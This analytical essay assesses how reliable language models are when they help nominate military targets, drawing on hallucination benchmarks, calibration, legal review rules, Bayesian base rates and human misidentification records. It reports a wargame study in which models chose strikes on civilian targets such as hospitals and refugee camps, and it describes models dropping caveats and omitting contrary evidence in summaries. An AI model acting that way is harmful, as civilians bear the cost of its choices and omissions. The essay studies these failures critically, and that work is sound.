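| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
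| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |

The last column leaves out partial answers. Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer chances to guess. The firm's November article gives no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra but ranks it second to Fable, so Astra's accuracy should be between 65% and 79%. It would be wrong on roughly 12% to 21% of all questions.

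The most relevant column depends on the model's task. Someone reading a confident sentence in a brief needs the last column, which gives the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one. The hallucination rate is more relevant to an analyst who asks which units have used the shed since spring, because the folder may well contain no answer, and then all that matters is whether the model's response makes that clear.

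But a low hallucination rate is not enough on its own. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the firm's list, 8%, belongs to a very small model called LFM3-1.7B. The rate also depends on the model's settings. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Different tests can also produce very different hallucination rates for the same model. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours, saying that it had made fixes so that the figures reflected its best estimate. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. Anyone who finds a hallucination rate in a procurement document should first ask for the formula and the questions used.

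Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Fable now scores 67 on a version from which the firm has removed the questions that had become too easy.

The larger problem for targeting is that the test measures recall. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. A model inside Maven is given documents to work from. That should reduce guessing, but a recall test can't show by how much. Recall also has little to do with whether a model drops caveats or merges separate sites.

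### Tests that supply the documents

Several other tests on the firm's list come closer. One has models reason over document sets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Another, built by the company Wisedocs, uses long, fragmented medical records like those insurance claims staff have to piece together. A patient's file resembles a target folder in that many people have added to it over several years and an early entry may no longer be true.

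The most useful design probably comes from a legal benchmark. The legal-software company Harvey supplies 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis then checks the work against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination gets no credit, whereas most benchmarks would give it nearly full marks. The harsher rule is right for a target nomination, because 19 accurate sentences about the railway siding do not offset a false one about what happens in the shed.

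*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than the original study supported, such as a finding about the patients in one trial turned into a claim about patients in general. The odds of such overgeneralization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts, and asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the size of the effect is out of date, and a medical abstract is not an intelligence report. But the study does show that a model can systematically drop caveats without inventing anything, and that an instruction in the prompt is a poor remedy.

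None of the tests on the firm's list uses intelligence reports or satellite imagery of possible targets. The closest is a Google DeepMind test in which models read visually dense files, including architectural drawings and engineering schematics. The armed forces may have their own classified tests.

### Calibration

Some of these errors would do less damage if a model reliably marked uncertain claims as uncertain. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it labels "80% likely" are true. Testers group claims by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of claims. Suppose 70 of 100 claims labelled 90% likely are true, and 60 of another 100 labelled 60% likely are true. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the average calibration error is 10 points.

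Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets writing standards for American intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. A model that changes "likely" to "almost certainly" in a summary adds at least 15 percentage points of confidence with no new evidence. A tester can check whether the summary preserves these terms.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, before the final stages of training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy. The further training that made it a helpful assistant weakened this match considerably. Later models may well be better calibrated, but the recall test can't establish this because it records only whether a model answers or abstains, not the confidence it states.

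A model that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident about sites with old intelligence. If a model labels 1,000 sites "90% likely to be military" and 900 of them are, it is perfectly calibrated across the whole set. But suppose 800 of the sites have recent reports and the model is right about 780 of them, while the other 200 rest on old database entries and it is right about 120. Only 60% of the sites with old entries are military, and a tester will miss this error unless they check the two groups separately.

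### Drinkall's simulated wars

One public study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), puts language models in something like a commander's position. It ran 90 simulated wars with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Drinkall chose these models, which are now old, because all three companies had links to Pentagon contracts, but warned that versions adapted for military use might behave differently.

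In each simulation, a single model plays six fictional countries. One of them, Oceana, has just attacked its neighbour, Eastland, with missiles and aircraft. Eastland has a powerful friend that has not yet joined in, and another country is trying to mediate. The war lasts 14 days. Each day, every country sends whatever messages it likes and picks up to three other actions from a menu of 30. The model then summarises the consequences, and all six countries read the summary before the next day. Half the menu consists of waiting, diplomacy, sanctions and shows of force. The other half consists of strikes, with five each on military targets such as an airbase, "dual-use" targets such as a power station, and civilian targets such as a hospital. Each model played 30 wars, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with only the name of the region changed.

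Drinkall uses four measures:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per war.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets.
- Mean SNCV, short for simulated non-combatant casualty value, is the average expected number of civilian deaths per dual-use or civilian strike. Every target has a fixed value, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, based on the average of three deadly incidents in a database of real conflicts.
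- Max SNCV takes the deadliest such strike in each war and averages those.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per war | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per war | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

LLaMA also accepted the most harm per strike, with a mean SNCV of 28.4 against Gemini's 17.6. All three models got worse as the wars went on. Their combined mean SNCV rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five, and the daily chance of a civilian strike rose from 2.5% to 25.3%. The region made no detectable difference to civilian strikes. With only 30 wars per model, some of the gaps between models are uncertain, and for the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between LLaMA and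 Gemini is statistically clear.

The range from 16.7% to 66.7% is the share of wars in which at least one of six countries chose a civilian strike at least once in 14 days, which gives each war 84 occasions for one. The six countries could take up to 252 actions per war, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes per war are about 1.4% of that maximum. That is still alarming when the target is a hospital or a refugee camp, but it is far from two-thirds of the targets being civilian.

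The set-up may also have inflated the results. Drinkall concedes that offering a menu in which half the options are strikes could encourage aggression, and there is no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often officers playing the same game would make the same choices. The civilian targets also differ between the main text, which lists a commercial airport, and the appendix, which lists a school instead and gives refugee camps a different casualty value.

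The study is decent evidence about how models choose targets. Off-the-shelf models playing governments at war sometimes picked a target plainly described as a refugee camp. Some models did this far more often than others, and it happened more often late in a crisis. These findings are relevant to anyone buying a model to propose or rank targets.

Every target on the simulation's menu came with a true label, so the simulation does not measure identification. The models never had to work out from conflicting reports what a building was, and Drinkall notes that the simulation leaves out uncertain information. A model that never chose anything called a school or a furniture factory would have a perfect civilian target rate. If a stale record then listed the furniture factory as a weapons factory, the same model could select it and still have a perfect score.

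### A test fit for the purpose

A proper test of identification would start with folders that resemble real ones, each containing dozens of reports of uneven quality, with duplicates, inconsistently spelled place names, and mostly irrelevant content. The testers also need to know what each building really is, and they have three imperfect ways to do this. They can inspect sites in friendly territory, though nobody there is trying to hide anything. They can use past cases that a later inspection settled, but these over-represent places that somebody had a reason to inspect, and the model's training data may include accounts of them. Or they can invent the folders, which gives them full control but tends to make the evidence too tidy. A sensible programme would combine all three.

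The testers then plant traps, at least one for each type of error. In some folders, the building changed hands years ago, and only a business licence in the thirty-first document shows it. Others contain two sites with nearly the same name, a caveat that reverses the meaning of a report, or a question that can't be answered from the folder. The stale records matter most, for the reason shown in the calibration example. If only a handful of folders have them, a model can fail every one and still get an excellent average score. How many folders the testers need depends on how rare the errors are and on the share of candidates that are lawful targets.

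Testers should score false positives and false negatives separately, because a single accuracy figure counts them equally. Mistaking a furniture factory for a missile workshop may get the factory's workers killed, while the opposite mistake leaves a missile workshop standing. Testers should also run the model on each folder several times, since it can give different answers to the same question.

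The test has to cover the whole system, not just the language model. In Maven, other software selects which documents the model sees, and the model may also take in labels from image recognition. If the search step fails to retrieve a relevant document, such as a business licence, even a model that is faithful to its sources will miss it. The test should also include analysts working with the model to realistic deadlines, and a comparison group doing the same job without it.

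Each new version needs to be tested again, even if it is better overall. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' general index. But it scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one of Artificial Analysis' coding tests, which involves answering questions, because it was more likely to omit key facts. A purchasing office would see an update like that as an improvement, but the new version might leave the business licence out of the summary.

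### Who has to test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, this determination requires test data. Lawyers reviewing a missile, for example, need measurements of its accuracy to judge whether it can hit a specific military objective.

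It is debatable whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that summarizes reports injures nobody, and few people would call it a weapon. But "means or method" is plainly meant to be wider than "weapon", and software that supplies the reason for attacking one building rather than another affects who dies at least as much as a bomb's guidance system does. Whether the article applies probably depends on the software's role. A search tool for old reports seems to fall outside it, but there is a strong case that a system that nominates buildings and ranks them for attack is part of a method of warfare. Even when the article applies, each state runs its own review, no outside body checks it, and the state has no duty to publish the result.

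The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its policy has required legal review of weapons since 1974. The policy's wording refers mainly to weapons and weapon systems, so it raises the same doubt and is harder to read broadly.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the American rule cited most often in this debate. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its demanding testing provisions call for verification of hardware and software, realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after changes to the system to check that nothing important has got worse. An office that followed these provisions would have a fair chance of catching a regression like the one in GPT-6.2 Sol.

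But the directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions such as identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them and ranking selected ones. The directive's testing rules apply if those functions run inside a weapon, but probably not if staff perform them in a separate application and then send the chosen coordinates to an aircraft.

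The directive could be read to cover the language model as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include the related equipment a weapon needs for self-sufficiency, and a Maven user can go from a detection to ordering a strike on one screen. But the aircraft and bombs worked before Maven existed, which suggests that they don't need it to be self-sufficient. As the directive stands, someone reviewing a target nomination should not assume that anyone tested the language model under it. They should ask for the test results, along with the model version, the settings and the date of the test.

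### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known argument of 2026 about military language models was over two limits in Anthropic's contract. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* summarises them as limits on mass surveillance and on killing without human involvement in the decision. The argument was only partly about reliability. In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a technical reason for the second limit, writing that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He allowed that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

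The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the model for every lawful purpose and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* goes further, reporting that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and by his account the dispute was about who sets the limits.

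Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck the label down. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that she left the military free to reject Claude over its restrictions and objected only to the wider punishment of the company. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). That court does not hear appeals from Lin's, so the September ruling seems to belong to a separate challenge. Neither ruling helps a targeting officer decide how far to trust a model's summary. The label is also little evidence about accuracy, since *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain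 risk'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the government more typically gives it to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states.

Anthropic's and the Pentagon's positions both place almost no restrictions on the ordinary use of a model in targeting. Anthropic's two limits cover mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so they permit a model to summarize reports on the workshop for a human officer. The Pentagon's formula permits this if it is lawful, but that test is partly circular, because whether an officer can lawfully act on a model's summary depends partly on how reliable such summaries are. Amodei also relies on the human to make up for the model's errors, but gives no evidence of how many the human will catch.

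If the dispute leads the military to replace Claude with another company's model, what it has learned about Claude's errors will not carry over. Hallucination rates among leading models range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that the error rate could change substantially.

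## Turning an error rate into confidence in one target

Suppose the Pentagon tests a tool properly and finds that it nominates 95% of the military sites it examines and 10% of the civilian ones. (These numbers are invented, like all the numbers about the fictional workshop below.) The tool then nominates the workshop. To judge how likely the nomination is to be wrong, the commander needs the share of nominated sites that are civilian. The test's 10% is instead the share of civilian sites that the tool nominates, so it doesn't mean that the nomination has a 10% chance of being wrong. That chance depends on both test results and on the base rate, which is the share of all the candidates under review that are lawful targets.

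### The base rate

The table shows what the same tool does with three different sets of 1,000 candidate sites.

| Military sites among the 1,000 | Military sites nominated | Civilian sites nominated | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 49% |

When only a tenth of the candidates are military, civilian sites outnumber military ones nine to one, so a tool that nominates 95% of military sites and 10% of civilian ones will nominate almost as many civilian sites as military ones. If it searched a city of 50,000 buildings, 500 of them military, it would nominate 475 military buildings and 4,950 civilian ones, so 91% of its nominations would be wrong.

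The general formula is Bayes' rule. In words, the odds that a site is military after a nomination are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the tool is to nominate a military site than a civilian one. In symbols, with *M* for military, *C* for civilian, *N* for a nomination, and *P(M | N)* for the probability of *M* given *N*:

*P(M | N) ÷ P(C | N) = [P(M) ÷ P(C)] × [P(N | M) ÷ P(N | C)]*

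Statisticians call the last bracket the likelihood ratio. Here it is 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5. If a tenth of the candidates are military, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 9.5 to 9, a 51% chance that the nomination is right. To reach 90%, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of 81. If it still nominated 95% of military sites, it could nominate no more than about 1.2% of civilian ones.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, but it is often possible to tell whether it is high or low. A model that re-orders a list of validated targets is probably working with mostly military sites, while one that proposes buildings nobody had thought of is probably working with mostly civilian ones. The base rate is also likely to fall during a war, because forces tend to strike the well-known sites first. To find as many new targets in the fifth week as in the first, staff have to search among less promising candidates,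 so the share of wrong nominations rises even though the software is the same. It therefore matters whether an error rate, including the one reported for Israel's Lavender, is a share of the nominations or of the civilians examined.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the specific doubt. One doubt is whether the army has left the workshop. If the old database entry is the main evidence in the folder, a model will probably write "repairs vehicles for the missile forces" whoever is in the workshop now. If it would write this 98% of the time when the army is still there and 90% of the time when the army has left, the ratio is about 1.1, and the commander learns almost nothing from the sentence about who is there.

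Confidence scores don't avoid the problem. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a controller for the US Army that would use an image classifier's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance to decide which detections an analyst must re-inspect. The rest would move to the next stage, and a human would still authorise every strike. They treat the classifier's score as the probability that the target is there, but warn that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data.

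The field can differ from the training data in its base rate, the share of candidate sites that are military. Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian sites, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 90% then represents a likelihood ratio of nine. If only a tenth of the candidates in the field are military, that ratio brings the odds to even, so a rule that approved every site with a 90% score would approve about as many civilian sites as military ones. Skipping the re-inspection would be most tempting in a major war, when Lowrance and his co-authors expect thousands of targets a day.

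### What a second report is worth

The usual way to resolve doubt about a report is to get a second one. Suppose the workshop is equally likely to be military or civilian, and an informant reports that it is military. If such a report is nine times as likely when a site is military as when it is civilian, the odds that the workshop is military rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises them to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. But if the second report only restates the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1. An officer who mistakes the restatement for a new source will think the chance of error is about 1.2% when it is 10%.

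For this calculation, two reports are independent if the only thing connecting them is what the building really is. Reports from two informants who heard the same rumour are not independent, nor are reports from two imagery analysts if the second called the lorries military because the first had.

Even the possibility that one source copied the other makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each source, working independently, labels about 90% of military sites and 10% of civilian ones "military", and there is a 50% chance that the second source copied the first. The second report then multiplies the odds that the site is military by only about 1.7 (0.95 ÷ 0.55). Starting from even odds, the two reports together raise the odds to about 16 to 1, compared with 81 to 1 if the sources were known to be independent.

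This is a particular problem with generated summaries. If thirty of the forty reports on the workshop repeat the old database entry, a model can write "multiple reports identify the site as a missile-force facility" without misstating anything. The sentence leaves out how many separate observations there were, which the reader needs to know.

People make the same mistake without software. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a special operations task force that was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria, in November 2016. Its operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. They struck a truck that had left the compound and treated what looked like secondary explosions as confirmation, which led to approval to strike three buildings. A later military assessment found no ammonium nitrate or secondary explosions, and concluded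 that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. The blast had reflected off a building near the truck, which looked like a second explosion. The military accepted that two civilians had died.

The flash should have counted as very weak evidence of explosives, because a missile hitting a truckload of cotton in the same spot would presumably have looked much the same. It was also not a usefully independent observation, since the people interpreting it already expected explosives.

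The case for a September 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul, which killed four civilians, had a similar flaw. The targeting staff had seen up to seven men outside, some of them opening and closing a gate for cars, and took this as a sign that Islamic State controlled access to the building. They saw no weapons, but discounted that because Islamic State fighters tended to hide theirs. That was reasonable, but if fighters and families both look unarmed, the absence of weapons isn't evidence for either. The case then depends almost entirely on men opening a gate, which families also do.

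### Mistakes over a campaign, and the size of a test

Most people would call a 99% chance of being right about one building reasonable certainty. But a 1% error rate means an average of ten mistakes in 1,000 strikes, and 130 across the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making none in 1,000 strikes is about 1 in 23,000.

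Mistakes in targeting are probably related, because many can come from a single cause, such as an outdated regional database. The expected number is still ten, but the mistakes come in batches. One campaign might have none and another fifty, so a first week without mistakes is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if mistakes were independent.

If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* unrelated cases without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, this chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches 299, so a tester needs about 300 error-free cases to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. At this confidence level, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of error-free cases, so a sales demonstration with 30 perfect folders shows only that the rate is below about 10%. If the system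 makes one mistake during the test, the 1% claim requires about 470 cases instead of 300.

The 300 cases must be of the kind the claim is about. Only civilian sites count toward a test of how often the tool wrongly nominates them, so a test set that is nine-tenths military needs 3,000 folders to include 300 civilian sites. A claim about old records needs its own 300 cases with old records. Running one folder 300 times tests the model's consistency, but it counts as only one case.

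A tool that passes the test may still not be accurate enough to use. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 candidates are military. If the tool wrongly nominates 1% of the civilian sites, it produces nine wrong nominations alongside 95 right ones, so nearly 9% of its nominations are wrong. To get that share below 1%, it can nominate no more than about 0.1% of civilian sites. Showing this again takes about 3,000 civilian cases without a wrong nomination, and someone must have established what each building really was. That is a lot of work, but it is reasonable to expect it of a force that plans to strike thousands of targets on a tool's advice.

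### How often people misidentify targets

A tool that makes some errors could still be an improvement if people make more. There is a fair amount of research on human misidentification in US operations, but most of it doesn't address that comparison.

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, concluded in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Troops often thought they were defending themselves against someone behaving suspiciously, such as a driver who ignored a warning at a checkpoint or a person digging beside a road. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, puts the share of civilian casualties caused by misidentification at about half. Commanders had assumed that civilians were dying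 because they were near real targets, and CNA thinks this assumption is partly why early efforts to reduce the harm failed.

These two findings are a small example of the independence problem. They should count as roughly one source, because CNA's representative at the Joint Staff wrote the 2013 report and both findings draw on the same body of work.

CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and divides misidentification into two types. In a *misperception*, civilians look or act like a threat. In a *misassociation*, correct information about a real target is attached to the wrong people or place. CNA found an early case in Iraq in 2003, when a pilot connected information about a threat with a location where civilians and friendly troops were. A language model makes the same kind of error when it merges two sites.

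The figures for the air war against Islamic State look very different. The journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had accepted just over 200 of these reports as credible. The New York Times, as quoted by Hathaway and Khan, found that misidentification was involved in 4% of the credible cases but was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at sites its reporters visited.

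Part of the gap between 4% and 50% comes from different definitions. Hathaway and Khan have a separate category for failing to detect civilians, which includes buildings that the military wrongly believed only Islamic State was using. In March 2017, the military struck a "headquarters" in Tabqa, Syria, based on a single report from the previous October that an Islamic State security chief had frequented it. A "weapons factory" in the same group of targets had been a bakery, and the intelligence on it was ten and twenty-eight months old. A lawyer reviewing PID would want to count cases like these. The figures also come from different wars, and the Afghan ones include checkpoint shootings while the others cover only air strikes.

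All of these percentages are shares of the incidents in which civilians came to harm, not of all strikes. Reading them as shares of strikes uses the wrong total, as does reading the tool's 10% as the chance that a nomination is wrong. If misidentification causes half of those incidents, it could still happen in one strike in ten or one in ten thousand.

The nearest thing to a rate per strike comes from an earlier investigation in Iraq by Khan and Anand Gopal, who checked 103 air strikes on the ground. In PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*, Khan said that 20 of the strikes had caused civilian casualties, and that about half of those had no discernible Islamic State target nearby. In ASU Now's *ASU professors say military is off when reporting civilian deaths* (2017), she called these likely misidentifications from poor or outdated intelligence.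 They amount to about ten strikes, or roughly 10% of the sample. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 5% to 17%, even if the 103 strikes were typical of the campaign.

The coalition's own numbers imply a much lower rate. According to Democracy Now!'s *Damning New Report Shows US Airstrikes* (2017), the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. If 4% of those 89 strikes involved misidentification, the rate would be about one strike in 3,900. This calculation is crude because the 4% comes from a somewhat different set of cases, but it suggests that the two estimates of how often people hit the wrong target differ by a factor of nearly 400.

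The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth about those 103 strikes because it is based on visits to the sites. In all the records Khan obtained, the military visited a site to collect evidence only once. But "no discernible target" is not quite the same as misidentification. In one case, an Islamic State fighter had left about half an hour before the strike. Neither estimate includes strikes that hit the wrong building but hurt nobody, so both may undercount misidentifications.

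This evidence shows that misidentification is a common human failure and that official counts probably understate it. It can't show whether a language model identifies targets better or worse than people do. A tool whose nominations were wrong 1% of the time would be far better than people by one estimate of human error and far worse by the other. Much of the human data also comes from split-second decisions, which are a poor comparison for nominating a building that has been in a database for nine years.

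The military has long known about the gaps in the data. The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) described some of the data it needed as "nonexistent". It also shows why totals matter. The number of civilian casualties caused by international forces in Afghanistan stayed roughly constant through 2009 and early 2010, but troops and operations increased, so the study concluded that casualties had fallen relative to activity.

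### Frequencies and the single case

Many lawyers would object to this approach. The legal test is whether the commander had a reasonable basis for believing that *this* building was a military objective, and a statistic about other buildings seems to be the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose 90 of the 100 sheds along a railway line hold missile trucks. A shed picked at random is 90% likely to be military, but nobody has identified it, and it would be strange to say the attacker had met the PID standard for all 100. Legal theorists call this kind of statistic "naked statistical evidence", and courts are wary of it too.

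An analyst also has to choose which frequency to use. The workshop can be grouped with buildings near a siding, buildings with nine-year-old entries or buildings the tool has nominated, and each group may contain a different share of military sites. There is no formula for choosing the right group.

The objection seems right that a high success rate can't replace evidence about the shed. But success rates still matter, because nearly all evidence about a single target depends on how reliable its source generally is. Armies have long used radar to trace shells back to their origin and fired at guns that nobody could see. According to Schmitt and Schauss, Geoffrey Corn treats such fire as justifiable in conventional fighting. It is reasonable largely because the radar is usually right and a shell's path usually leads back to a gun.

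International lawyers have also argued from a success rate. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee advised the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal on whether to investigate. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) quotes the committee's view that if precautions have worked in "a very high percentage of cases", a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate. But the committee could hardly have measured that percentage because, as it conceded in the report the tribunal published, it had obtained very little usable information about attacks in which no civilians were killed or injured.

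If a high success rate can excuse a mistake, a low one should make the mistake harder to excuse. Hathaway and Khan complain that scholars treat mistakes in war as single events and pay little attention to patterns. Those patterns bear on what a commander knew. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and Hathaway and Khan find substantial, though not universal, agreement that reckless attacks causing disproportionate civilian deaths can be war crimes. A commander who has seen test results in which half of a tool's nominations were civilian sites can't later claim not to have known about the risk. Recklessness is harder to show if the commander never asked for the results, which creates an awkward incentive not to ask, but not asking also makes it harder to defend the belief that the target was military as reasonable.

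Forces can also act on frequencies during a war. CNA tracked the monthly share of operations in Afghanistan that harmed civilians. In January 2011 it saw the rates rising for several types of operation and alerted the headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rates came back down. CNA cautions that terrain or enemy tactics can raise the rate, so an increase isn't necessarily the force's fault. But a staff that uses a model to nominate targets could keep the same kind of record, by type of site and age of intelligence.

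If the tool is often wrong about sites with old entries, and its nomination is the only evidence about the workshop, a reviewer has enough reason to reject the nomination. Even if the tool is nearly always right about such sites, the reviewer has a reason to take the nomination seriously but still has to find out who is using the shed.

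## Checking the identification in a nomination a model helped to write

A target nomination usually reaches its reviewer as a few confident sentences. To judge whether they amount to positive identification (PID), the reviewer has to trace each claim back to something a person or sensor observed. Intelligence officers did this long before language models, but models make it more necessary because a model's paragraph reads equally well whether it is based on thirty observations or one.

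### Building 14

The example is a warehouse at the edge of a market town, as fictional as the missile-truck workshop. The target list calls it Building 14. An analyst gives a model three reports and asks for a paragraph for the target folder. The model writes:

> Building 14 is an ammunition depot of the 3rd Rocket Brigade. Two reports identify it as the brigade's depot, the later one from June 2026. Drone footage from September 2026 shows trucks unloading crates there at night.

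These are the three reports:

| Author | Date of report | Date of observation | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who met an informant | February 2023 | January 2023 | The informant saw the brigade's soldiers stacking rocket crates in the hall |
| Allied intelligence service | June 2026 | None of its own | "Ammunition depot, 3rd Rocket Brigade", with an endnote citing the informant's report |
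| Drone footage analyst | September 2026 | September 2026 | Trucks unloaded crates at night. The crates look slatted, like fruit crates, and the guard post that stood at the gate in 2023 has gone |

The reviewer starts by splitting the paragraph into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The paragraph claims that the building stores ammunition, that the ammunition belongs to the 3rd Rocket Brigade, that two reports identify the depot, that the later report dates from June 2026, and that trucks unloaded crates there at night in September. The word "is" also implies that the ammunition is there now. If the claims aren't separated, a reader who knows that the sentence about the trucks is accurate will tend to believe the sentence about the ammunition too.

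Next, the reviewer traces each claim to its original report and reads it. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells analysts to cite "the most original source" that has the information in usable form, and the Joint Chiefs apply the directive to target folders. For Building 14, the allied report leads to an endnote and the endnote leads to the informant, so the claim about ammunition comes from one man who looked into the hall in January 2023. If a claim leads to no report, or to a report that doesn't contain it, the reviewer strikes it out. A model that prints a citation after every sentence speeds this up, but somebody still has to open each document, because the citation alone shows at most that the document exists.

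The reviewer then dates each report, which is difficult because the observation, the written report and the folder entry can all have different dates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) puts a "date of last information" at the head of each entry in a target folder, but defines it as the date when someone created or revised the entry. An analyst who corrects a spelling mistake in 2026 could therefore give a 2017 fact a 2026 date. ODNI's sourcing directive is better on this point because it requires a note wherever the information is much older than the report containing it.

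Suppose the informant was 90% likely to be right in January 2023, and that a brigade like this one abandons 30% of its depots each year. The chance that the depot is still there three years and eight months later is 0.9 × 0.7^3.67, or about 24%. Nobody would know the abandonment rate exactly, but an analyst who can't estimate it at all has little basis for writing that the depot "is" there.

To guard against old information, the Joint Chiefs have each command set an intelligence cut-off date, and a target comes off the list if the information about its function is older than that. Staff should then vet and validate the target again before putting it back. The safeguard works only if staff compare the cut-off with the date the information was gathered. If they used the date of the allied report instead of the date of the informant's visit, Building 14 could easily stay on the list when it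 should probably come off.

The next check is whether the reports are independent. Intelligence officers call it *circular reporting* when a claim comes back by another route and looks like confirmation. The allied report is an example, and it accounts for one of the nomination's two faults. It makes a single observation appear as two reports and look more than three years more recent than it is. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to add a statement about their sources as a whole, including which ones are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". Asking the model to draft that statement would have been more useful than asking it for a paragraph.

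The same question applies to votes from other agencies. In vetting, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies for imagery and signals intelligence vote on whether the folder describes the target correctly. Under the 2016 standards, an agency abstains if it has no intelligence or expertise of its own on the target, so a vote to concur should mean it has some. But two agencies might both concur because each holds a copy of the informant's report.

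Looking for contrary evidence takes the most reading. A summary doesn't show what it omits, so the reviewer has to read the cited reports in full and search the folder for documents that the model did not cite. This reveals the nomination's other fault, which is that the model left out the slatted crates and the missing guard post. A fruit wholesaler would also unload crates at night, before the morning market, so the only recent observation fits a fruit warehouse at least as well as a depot. A test that only compared the model's paragraph with the reports would miss this fault, because every sentence in the paragraph matches one of them.

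Target folders have a field for "intelligence gaps", which the Joint Chiefs describe as "What We Don't Know". They do not require the field for vetting, but a reviewer should ask for it anyway. For Building 14, the entry would be "contents since January 2023".

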